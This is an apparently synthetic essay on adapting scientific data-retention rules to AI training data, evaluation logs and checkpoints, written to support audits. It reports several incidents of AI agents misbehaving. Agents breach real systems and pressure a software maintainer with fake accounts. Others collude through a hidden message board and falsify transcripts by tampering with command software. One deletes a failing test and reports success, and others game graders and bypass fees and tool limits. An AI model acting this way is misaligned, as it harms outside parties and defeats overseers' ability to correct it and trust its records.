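# Research data retention rules as a model for keeping AI training data, evaluation logs and model checkpoints for audit

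## What is a research data retention rule, and what would an AI developer keep under one?

A research data retention rule requires scientists or their institutions to keep the records behind their results for some time after the work ends. Funders attach such rules to grants, universities adopt their own, and regulators impose them by law in some fields. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also publish results that someone may want to check years later, such as test scores, descriptions of what a model can do, and statements that the risk of releasing it is low.

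Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and reports that it refused 97 percent of dangerous requests in testing. In 2030, after an accident, an auditor asks how the company ran the test. The report is still online, but the company deleted the test logs in 2028, in good faith, to free up server space. The auditor cannot find out what the requests were, how the graders scored a reply that refused and then partly complied, or whether customers received the version the company tested, and so cannot verify the 97 percent figure.

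Old logs can reveal incidents that a developer didn't know about. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have run offline. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. If the company had deleted test transcripts after six months, this one would have been gone before anyone there knew there was something to look for.

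### The four parts of a rule

A complete retention rule specifies what someone must keep, for how long, who holds it and who may use it. The *Policy framework on research data* from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, is a short text that covers all four. It applies to the organisations EPSRC funds.

Research organisations must keep the data that EPSRC-funded research produces for at least ten years, a minimum known as the retention period. The retention clock, the event that starts this period, is the end of the researchers' privileged access to the data or, if other people have used them, the last request for access. The custodian, the person or body that holds a record and is responsible for its safekeeping, is the research organisation, which must allocate the work of looking after the data among its staff. Every published paper must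 state how, and on what terms, readers can access the supporting data. If the organisation restricts access, it must publish its reasons and the conditions for access. EPSRC's example is a non-disclosure agreement for a business with a legitimate interest in commercially confidential data. This is a form of controlled access, in which approved people use unpublished data under set conditions.

A rule that lacks one of these parts tends to fail in practice. If it sets a retention period but names no custodian, the data can end up on the laptop of a researcher who has changed jobs. Someone who doubts the result may also be unable to see the data, however well the custodian keeps them, if the rule sets no terms of access.

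EPSRC is one of seven research councils inside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In October 2026 UKRI published a single policy to replace multiple earlier ones, including EPSRC's framework. The new policy applies to funding opportunities that open on or after 1 April 2027.

### Documenting, keeping and disclosing

Research funders distinguish three duties that discussions of AI transparency often conflate. Documenting means writing a description of the material for a reader, keeping means preserving the material itself, and disclosing means letting someone else see either one. An organisation can meet any one of these duties without meeting the others. EPSRC requires organisations to publish a description of their data within 12 months of generating them, to preserve the data for the retention period, and to give access on stated terms.

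Researchers can keep or publish documentation without the data it describes. The draft policy that UKRI (2025) put out for consultation would have them keep the description when they delete data, ideally with a note that the data are gone and why. When they cannot share data for legal or ethical reasons, the draft would still have them publish a description if they are allowed to, so that outsiders know the data exist.

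With each major model, frontier developers publish a system card, a long report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. But a system card can contain errors that readers can't detect from the card alone. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of one benchmark, but the company had not yet made that change in the runs behind the published scores. An auditor with the records of those runs could determine which grader produced the scores.

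The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case in which it mattered which records a company kept. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models disabled the filters against biological weapons questions. It also disabled the logging of flagged conversations, so a retention rule that covered only that log would have preserved nothing to review. Because the raw transcripts survived, Anthropic could run one of its models over every human turn from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that did not, along with a sample of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

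A developer can disclose records to an outside reviewer without publishing them. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using material that the company did not release to the public. It found, among other things, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising an internal survey on the use of its model. The public learned of this small error without seeing the confidential material.

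### Why science keeps data, and which reason applies to AI

Funders give two reasons for these requirements. Other researchers can check published results, and they can use the data for something new. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2020) gives both reasons in its data sharing policy, as does UKRI in its October 2026 policy. EPSRC's list of benefits includes catching faulty data, pooling datasets for a stronger analysis, and teaching students.

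An AI audit needs retained records mainly for checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties audit the leading AI companies, with secure access to non-public information. The auditors would assess the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards and verify their safety and security claims. Neither task requires letting the public download a training corpus.

What a good rule requires depends on the reason for keeping the data. A rule meant for reuse favours open licences, common file formats and the datasets with the most scientific value. A rule meant for checking favours complete records and proof that nobody has altered them, and it covers material of no further interest, such as failed runs and the outputs of a discarded grader. Checking can also be done in a locked room, so the files need not be published. The two reasons overlap when someone uses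 old records to check something new. Anthropic's staff produced the January transcripts to measure hacking skill, then searched them in August for signs of internet access, which the original test was not meant to measure. Auditors will often want to do the same with old logs, and they can't if the company kept only what its original question required.

### Three kinds of AI record

The training corpus is all the data a developer uses to train a model, at every stage. For a language model, the first stage uses an enormous amount of text and code. The company copies this material from the web, buys it under licence or draws it from its own products, then filters it and removes duplicates. Later stages add smaller sets, such as example answers written by people, ratings of the model's replies, and practice tasks that a program can score. A company can record this material in a data manifest,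 which lists the items with their sources, dates, filters and digital fingerprints (short codes that no longer match if someone changes the file). The manifest is far smaller than the corpus, but it doesn't show what a particular document contained.

An evaluation log is the full record of a test. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the core of this record the "transcript". It contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls (such as a web search or a computer command) and the tools' output. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs. They say it should also include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading is itself a source of error. The inputs can be hard to recover because some come from the benchmark, some from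 the software that gives the model its tools and prompts, and some from the company that supplies the model.

They argue against relying on the score alone by citing what people have found by reading logs. Some agents had inflated their scores by looking up the answers online or rewriting the code that graded them. Other scores were too low. On a benchmark of airline customer service, faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused one measure to understate the agents' performance by nearly 50 percent. Readers can't detect either kind of error from the published scores.

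Model artefacts are the files needed to run or rebuild the model. The most important is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training, sometimes with the data needed to resume from there. Engineers save checkpoints regularly so that they do not have to restart training from the beginning after a crash. Model artefacts also include training code, configuration files and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user's first message.

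Research rules are least developed for this third kind. UKRI's 2025 draft policy separated research data from other "research-relevant digital objects", such as software, models and workflows, with their parameter settings and random number seeds. The draft set requirements only for the data and their descriptions and left the other objects for later. According to UKRI (2026), the final policy contains high-level expectations for software and the other objects.

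Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents used all three kinds of record. Staff read the transcripts. They also re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, editing the evidence to test whether clearer signs of a real target would change the models' behavior. For Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs mostly made no difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff then searched models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the faulty reasoning, and found no single cause. With transcripts alone, they could have done only the first of these steps. Anthropic's early reading of the transcripts was that the models believed they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that interpretation as too strong.

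### What is the finding when a company calls its model safe?

Funders define research data by their purpose. EPSRC's *Policy framework on research data* defines them as the recorded factual material that the scientific community retains and accepts as "necessary to validate research findings". The US regulation on federal grants uses nearly the same wording in its *Intangible property* section, published in the eCFR. The University of Oxford includes whatever supports a project's observations or outputs, and anything that the law requires. All three definitions start from a finding and cover what a sceptic would need to test it.

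The finding of a scientific paper is usually easy to locate, but a statement that a model poses little risk depends on many smaller claims. The sabotage section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) numbers these claims. One concerns what to expect from experience with earlier models and from the incentives in training, and another concerns the results of tests before release. Anthropic bases its overall rating on such claims, but the rating is a judgement, which nobody can replicate as they would an experiment. When METR reviewed the section on automated research, it found the evidence there inadequate for the conclusion that the risk was very low, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Later in the year Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts against its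 developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the security incidents.

The workable reading treats each factual claim behind the judgement as a finding and requires the company to keep the records that support it. An auditor could then check the score, the survey count or the number of incidents, and debate the rating with the company from the same facts. Some of those facts, such as whether a filter was switched on in a given month, lie outside the training data, evaluation logs and model checkpoints. No log of a pre-release test would have revealed the gap on the contractor platforms, which led Anthropic to revise a February rating after the fact.

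The funders' wording would need changes to fit AI developers. Under the US regulation, a published finding is one that appears in a peer-reviewed journal or that a federal agency publicly cites in developing an action with the force of law. A system card never meets the first test and rarely meets the second. NIH's version fits better because it covers data of sufficient quality to validate and replicate findings, whether or not the data support a publication. Under that version, a developer that ran twenty tests and reported twelve would keep the logs of all twenty. But both NIH and the US regulation leave out preliminary analyses and communications with colleagues, where an auditor might find out why a company chose one rating over another.

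A more serious problem with relying on what a scientific community accepts is that a rule based on common practice in AI testing would currently require very little. Kirgis and colleagues observe that most benchmarks for AI agents still report only pass rates, and that prominent leaderboards have only begun to release logs. The rule's writers would therefore have to specify which records developers must keep.

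### The argument for borrowing the rules

The case for applying research rules to frontier developers is based on an analogy. Scientists must keep records so that other people can check their claims. Frontier developers make claims that matter to the public, and decisions about release, funding and use depend on those claims. So developers should keep their records under similar rules.

The funders' own texts support the first premise as a statement of purpose, but evidence is needed to show whether the rules achieve that purpose. The corrections to the system card and the survey count support the second, since they show that developers' claims contain errors that records can expose. The argument leaves open who would impose the rules, since a funder can make retention a condition of its money but most frontier developers do not depend on grants. It also assumes, without stating it, that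 AI records resemble research data closely enough for the same rules to work. That resemblance may fail at three points.

One difficulty is the volume of data. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in its search for further incidents, and those were records from only one company, not including the training corpus or checkpoints. UKRI's draft partly addresses this problem for scientific research by accepting a deliberate decision to dispose of data after a proper assessment. An AI rule would need to specify for itself what a company may throw away.

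Research data rules also make exceptions for commercial secrets. EPSRC accepts that commercial concerns can limit the release of data, and the US regulation excludes trade secrets from its definition of research data. This is workable for a university because most of its data fall outside the exception. For a frontier AI developer, the exception could cover the training corpus, the weights and the more revealing logs, which make up most of what an auditor would want to examine.

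The last is deletion law. A training corpus contains personal information and copyrighted works, and privacy or copyright law may require a company to destroy material that a retention rule would require it to keep. More storage or a stricter confidentiality agreement would not resolve that conflict, because obeying either rule would mean breaking the other.

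## What does an audit of a frontier AI model need to have been kept?

The auditor needed the logs of one test to verify the 97 percent refusal rate. Other questions require different records, and a company may have kept all the records needed for one question but none for another. The table lists five questions auditors are likely to ask, the minimum record needed to answer each, and what auditors could not learn from a summary report such as a system card.

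| Auditor's question | Minimum record | What a summary report cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer obtain the score as described? | Full transcripts of every run, including failed and discarded runs; the test questions; the versions of the grader and of the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and prompts); sampling settings and limits on computing | Whether the model solved the tasks or cheated, how the grader treated borderline answers, and which runs the developer left out |
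| Were the test questions in the training data? | The text of the training corpus, or a searchable index of it, for every stage of training; the exact test questions; dates for both | Whether copies or paraphrases slipped past the developer's own check |
| Did the training data contain a given source or harmful material? | A data manifest; the filters, with their versions and settings; a list of what they removed; the corpus text where the manifest cannot settle the matter | What the filters missed |
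| What did an agent do during an incident? | Transcripts of all runs from the period, with reasoning, tool calls and the time of each action; network and system logs that the agent could not reach | The order of events, the agent's reasoning, and whether other runs played a part |
| Can an auditor test the same model again? | The exact checkpoint; the system prompt, safeguards and software that ran with it; a transcript to restart from | How the model would have behaved if one detail had been different |

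### Checking a reported score

A score depends on the conditions of the test as well as on the model. AISI has found that measured capability changes when evaluators raise the cap on how much computing an agent may use, so two honest teams can report different scores for the same model. The number of attempts also matters, because a model picks each word partly by chance, to a degree controlled by the sampling settings. A model that solves a task in 20 percent of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "89 percent" can't tell which test the developer ran.

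Auditors also need the grader that actually ran, because a published description of a benchmark may not match it. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given software weakness to break in and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. The agents found a way to calculate the flag without breaking in, but they had read the paper on the benchmark and expected a grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without breaking in. OpenAI's version had no such check, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so the agents could have submitted the calculated flag for a perfect score. An auditor who relied on the paper would also have wrongly assumed that the grader checked transcripts.

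The transcripts would also help an auditor judge whether a score on this benchmark is plausible. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, so a model that doesn't cheat should not score much above 70 percent. A higher score would be a reason to look for cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so these checks are worth making routinely.

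The short account that an agent writes when it finishes a task is a poor substitute for the full transcript, even though transcripts are long. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2 percent of them. In one, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning, a few lines earlier, mentioned the deletion. A custodian who kept only the closing report would have lost the evidence that the report was false.

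### Searching the training data

If a test's questions were in the training corpus, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. An auditor can check for an exact copy of the test file by computing its fingerprint and looking for it in the data manifest. But changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, and a question pasted into a forum post is part of a longer page with its own fingerprint. To find those copies, the auditor has to search the text of the corpus for long runs of words that also appear in the test. That search still misses translations and paraphrases, which require closer reading of the likely passages.

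Dates help the auditor narrow the search for test questions in the training data. A question written after the developer finished collecting its data cannot be in that data, unless its writer took it from an older source. But developers add practice tasks and example answers long after they collect the web text, so the auditor needs a date for every stage of training. The auditor also needs the exact version of the questions used in the test, because benchmark maintainers correct and replace them.

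An auditor can likewise prove that a particular source or harmful material was in the training data with one matching document, but proving that it was absent requires a complete record of everything the model trained on. Suppose a developer states that it removed dangerous biology from the corpus. An auditor can use the filter's code and settings to see what it should have caught, and the list of removed items to see what it did catch. To find what it missed, the auditor needs the text that remained, which is far larger than the manifest.

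Records of the first stage of training may not be enough for an audit. In October 2026 AISI reported on data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. Filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. An auditor with only the records of the original filter could not tell whether later training had restored the ability the filter was meant to prevent.

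### How much the auditor takes on trust

An auditor who relies less on the company's word has to see more of this material. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, defines an audit as independent checking of a company's claims and practices that requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". That information includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors' access to it should be proportionate to the audit's scope and the level of assurance the audit is meant to provide.

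The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risk across the company. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they can rule out material deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

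What a developer needs to keep depends on the level. At AAL-1, a well-chosen set of logs could be enough. At AAL-2, the auditor has more reason to choose which runs to read, and the developer has to keep them all because it can't know in advance which ones the auditor will choose. AAL-4 would require some proof that the developer had not altered or withheld any records.

A company can store everything on the paper's list except staff interviews. People leave and forget, so an audit held years later depends on what they wrote down at the time. Under the proposal, audit findings would also state their assumptions and lapse when a key assumption stopped being true. To apply this rule to a past period, an auditor would need dated records of the system's configuration.

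Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in wide access. Three investigations from the second half of 2026 are a more practical test of which records an audit needs, because the investigators had to work with whatever records existed.

### Reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI's ExploitGym tests involved tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal software library. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to work out what had happened between 7 and 13 July.

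They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a copy of the message board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and METR pieced the message board together into more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

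METR received the most useful records late. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR suspected that most of the relevant activity was missing, and when OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, it estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of that activity. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, using a simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board. From the larger set, METR learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

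A company that keeps only the logs it considers relevant could not later change the first of those two selections. OpenAI could correct its choice within days because the other transcripts still existed. It could not have done so three years later under a rule that let it discard whatever it had not linked to the incident.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, then checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording a timestamp when each action happens takes very little storage or computing.

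OpenAI also erased records when it tried to fix the problem. Agents had been leaving messages in the software library since at least late June. OpenAI investigated after an outage on 4 July, and on 6 July it replaced the library with a fresh copy, which erased all the earlier messages. METR saw one transcript from before that date. OpenAI had a good security reason to replace the library, but an engineer closing a security hole may not realise that the same files are evidence. A retention rule for incidents would have to require companies to copy the affected files before making repairs.

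METR took some details of the break-in from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's technical timelines, but these did not show why the agents attacked. From the transcripts and messages, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym was scored, and that stealing answer keys mattered less. Without those records it would have had no basis for that conclusion, and the more obvious explanation, that the agents attacked to steal the answers, would probably have gone unchallenged.

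### Running the model again from a saved transcript

AISI had its own incident in the same month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test in which the agents had internet access by design. Ten of the 122 runs, which covered several models, involved unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

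Network monitoring revealed the problem before anyone had read a transcript, so an auditor of such an incident would want the network records too. AISI also needed the logs of all 122 runs, because the ten in which something went wrong could show what the conduct was but not how common it was. An investigator can't always treat each run separately, either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a run in which the agent deliberately left its account details in a public place for agents in other runs to find.

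During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that its targets were simulated characters in the exercise. The original transcript did not show whether this was an honest mistake or an excuse. In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined the question by replaying the scenario. Anthropic had taken a similar approach to its own incidents.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They condensed it with the same process as the original test, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can keep working. They then edited the summary, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some trials they let the model continue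 for up to 50 turns, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. A simulator with no internet connection stood in for the outside world, using information from the original transcripts.

After about four edits, the model was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. An honest mistake about the target therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The replay was inexact because the model worked from an edited summary and the simulator generated the replies it received, but it gave the researchers evidence about causes that they could not have got by rereading the log.

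The experiment required the transcript, the condensing process, the model itself and its complete reasoning. The researchers used the reasoning to count how often each model considered possible harm before attacking anyway. The share ranged across models from 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which the model attacked.

METR could not do the same at OpenAI. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. Judging by METR's account, OpenAI had preserved the model, but no investigator could run it. Whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI, and METR could not have tested that without the model anyway.

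A preserved model and transcript do not guarantee a useful replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also could not determine whether Mythos 5's training had caused the gap between its answers and its actions, which would have required detailed information about the training process. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to address that question. An incident investigator may therefore need the training records as well as the logs.

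### Searching old logs for new problems

The third investigation concerned milder conduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the cases into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

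Such behaviour is hard to detect from results. An agent that gets around a fee makes different tool calls from one that had permission but returns the same data, so a grader that checks only the answer would mark both correct. Some of the cases came from the company's internal use of Claude, so a retention rule limited to evaluation logs would not have covered them. To notify an agency, the company also had to know which website its model had visited and what the model had done there.

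Anthropic's search of its logs over the summer shows how much the results depend on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, including the one with the January incident. For a wider scan, the company narrowed about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million by looking for signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review those. This scan found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

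The October cases do not contradict that result, because Anthropic considers them significantly less severe. But they show that a clean scan is a weak reason to delete the records it covered. If the company had kept only the 9.2 million transcripts, less than 2 percent of the total, anyone looking later for a problem that left different signs would have had to rely on the first filter's selection. Automated monitors can also miss problems. Järviniemi and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's analysis, note that one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

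Outsiders can check little of the October report. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and limited the detail, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable in a public document, but readers have to take the word "minimal" on trust. An auditor would need the transcripts and, in some cases, the website operators' records, since a transcript contains only what the website sent back to the agent. For one of the earlier incidents, Anthropic released the transcript so that others could build on its analysis.

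### Gaps and false entries

Logs are reliable evidence only if they are complete and unaltered. To test whether its transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, and the agent or script that had probably written the message for six more. From this, METR estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity, but only a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. Some transcripts stopped early, and others had lost sections when an agent's working environment reset. METR could measure these gaps this way because OpenAI had kept two separate records of the same events.

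The message board may not have been intact when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out.

The analysis was also open to error. METR did most of it with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and an early search for deception missed the falsified entries. If the original transcripts are kept, someone can repeat the analysis with a better tool.

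In science, researchers are the main people with a motive to alter the data, and the thing they study cannot edit the records. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. These were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out more skilful versions that would be harder to see. An AI retention rule therefore has to protect the records from the system under test as well as from the company.

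Storing the log where the agent cannot reach it solves only part of this problem. Agents often edited the log files inside their own working environments, but this did not affect METR's transcripts, which OpenAI had recorded by a separate mechanism. The false entries in the transcripts appeared because the agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands, so that it ran one command and returned the output of another. OpenAI's logging system recorded the output just as the software returned it.

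## How long must funded researchers keep data, and how would those periods fit an AI model?

Most of the records in the 2026 investigations were only weeks or months old. But an auditor who arrives five or ten years after a model's release can use only the records the company has kept. Which records survive depends on how long the retention period lasts and what event starts it, and research rules differ widely on both.

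The American rule for federal grants is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Record retention requirements*. In Britain, the EPSRC framework that UKRI publishes still applies to grants from funding opportunities that open before April 2027. Another UKRI council, the Medical Research Council (MRC), sets out its own rules in *Retention framework for research data and records* (2026). Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains the legal periods for drug trials in *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records*. Germany's main research funder, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), covers archiving in *Guideline 17* of the code of conduct it last updated in January 2025. Australian institutions follow *Management of Data and Information in Research* (2019), a guide from the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) and two partner bodies.

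| Rule | Retention period | Retention clock starts at | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal grants, Code of Federal Regulations | 3 years, or until any litigation, claim or audit ends | Submission of the final financial report | All records of the award; research data not named |
| EPSRC framework, UKRI | At least 10 years | End of privileged access, or the last access request if others have used the data | Data from EPSRC-funded research |
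| Draft policy of April 2025, UKRI | At least 10 years | Publication or last known reuse, whichever is later | Data needed to validate published findings |
| Basic research, MRC | At least 10 years | Completion of the study | Mainly staff whom UKRI employs; advisory for other MRC-funded researchers |
| Population health and clinical studies, MRC | At least 20 years | Completion of the study | As for basic research |
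| Drug trials, MHRA | At least 25 years | The day after the trial ends | Essential trial documents, if the sponsor applied on or after 28 April 2026; participants' medical files in all trials |
| Advanced therapies, MHRA | At least 30 years | Expiry of the product | Records that trace each product |
| German code, DFG | Generally 10 years, less with a stated reason | The date the results become public | Data, usually raw, behind public findings |
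| Australian guide, NHMRC | Generally at least 5 years; 12 months to permanent for some types | Publication | All research at Australian institutions |

The UKRI row comes from the draft policy. UKRI revised the text after consultation, so the retention clause in the October 2026 policy may differ. For grants under the older policies, the period depends on which council funds the grant. UWE Bristol's *Know your funder requirements* lists a minimum of three years from the end of project funding for the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), compared with the MRC's twenty years for clinical work. The EU's Horizon Europe programme asks for at least five years and preferably ten, according to King's College London's *Funder data policies*.

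The *UK Research and Innovation research data policy* covers "models" as well as data, but its draft defined them as digital representations of physical objects, processes or systems. That definition fits a climate simulation better than a chatbot's weights. A university laboratory that trained a language model on a UKRI grant could have read the draft's ten-year retention period as covering the test results behind its paper but not the checkpoint it had tested.

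### Does the American rule cover research data?

The American regulation requires grant recipients to keep "all Federal award records" and gives financial records, supporting documentation and statistical records as examples. Its special cases concern equipment, project income and overhead rates. It never mentions research data, although another section of the same regulations defines the term.

A broad reading of "all" records includes any dataset that the grant paid for. A narrow reading covers only the accounts, so a laboratory could delete its DNA sequences as long as it kept the invoice for the sequencer. The broad reading protects more data but also limits agencies, because the regulation bars them, with a few exceptions, from imposing any other retention requirement. If research data are award records, an agency that wants them kept for ten years has to use one of those exceptions,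 such as notifying the recipient in writing of the longer period. If they are not, the regulation neither protects the data nor stops the agency from setting its own period.

An AI rule with the same wording would have the same gap. A developer could keep its contract with an outside testing firm and the computing bill, delete the transcripts, and argue that it had complied. To prevent this, the rule would have to name evaluation logs, data manifests and checkpoints.

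The exception for disputes is more useful. If litigation, a claim or an audit begins before the three years are up, the recipient must keep the records until the matter is closed. If a model's three years ended in June 2030, an audit that began in May would require the company to keep the logs, but by July it might have lawfully deleted them. The University of New South Wales's *Retention periods for records relating to research* (2025) sets a broader test. Staff may not destroy records needed for litigation, inquiries or investigations that are known or "reasonably anticipated", or records that may bear on an allegation of research misconduct. Under that test, a company would usually have to stop deleting records after a serious accident, even before anyone had filed a claim.

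### Why some data have to stay longer

The MRC calls its approach "risk-proportionate". It sets a minimum retention period for every study, with longer retention and closer management for riskier or more valuable ones, because long storage costs money. Researchers who propose to keep data longer than the minimum must justify it.

The longest periods apply to research that puts people at risk. The MRC suggests at least 25 years for research with an invasive medical intervention or vulnerable participants. For studies involving pregnancy or children, researchers should consider keeping the records until the child turns 25, if that is later. Harm from a treatment can take decades to appear, and doctors then need to find the people who received it. Under Australia's national ethics statement, as UNSW quotes it, researchers should keep records long enough to trace participants if late health effects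 emerge. UNSW adds that claimants can reopen a workers' compensation case at any time in their lives, so researchers may have to keep some records for about 70 years after the project.

Britain lengthened its retention periods for drug trials in April 2026. A sponsor that applied to run a trial before 28 April must keep the main trial file for five years, and one that applied later must keep it for 25. The MRC lists 30 years as the minimum for advanced therapies, which are treatments based on genes, cells or tissues, but the MHRA applies that period only to the records that trace each product.

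Another reason is that some data cannot be recreated. The UKRI draft allowed for indefinite storage of valuable observations that are hard to repeat, and the NHMRC lists uniqueness first among its criteria for what to keep. Under the New South Wales rules that UNSW follows, research data go to a permanent archive if they would be costly or impossible to reproduce, are controversial, are of high public interest, or come from the first use of an innovative technique. The test records of a frontier model would often meet more than one of these conditions.

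Evaluation logs are also hard to replace. A company that still has the checkpoint can rerun the test, but the new transcripts will differ from the old ones by chance. Once the company deletes the checkpoint, it can't rerun the test at all. The case for keeping logs longer is therefore stronger if a rule lets companies delete checkpoints early.

Funders also want data kept longer when they expect a dispute. The MRC wants researchers to keep data behind a high-profile publication that someone may challenge. Patents can lead to disputes for as long as they last, so some universities count the retention period from the patent's expiry. The University of Adelaide's *Data Retention and Preservation* sets the period at seven years after the patent expires, or ten if the data come from a clinical trial. If a developer patented a training method in 2027 and the patent ran for twenty years, the developer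 would have to keep the related data until 2054 under the seven-year rule. But frontier developers protect much of their work as trade secrets, which have no expiry date to count from.

Whether AI records need retention periods as long as those for medicine depends on how long problems take to find. In the cases known so far, the delays were short. Anthropic found the January 2026 incident after about seven months, and the gap in the filters on its contractor platforms lasted about a year. A three-year rule would have covered both. But the models were new at the time, so a problem that takes ten years to appear could not yet have been found. These cases support a minimum of a few years but don't settle whether 25 years is needed.

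If the MRC's method were applied to AI and the retention period depended on a model's risk rating, the developer would set that rating at release, when it knows least about how the model behaves in use. It might have to raise the rating later, as Anthropic did in 2026. The MRC partly allows for such changes. It notes that a study's significance may become clear only later, and it suggests reviewing what is stored between five and twenty years, when researchers can also consider destroying data from basic research, and again after twenty. A review can extend the period only for records that still exist, so developers would need to keep every model's records, whatever its rating, until at least the first review.

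### One model under ten rules

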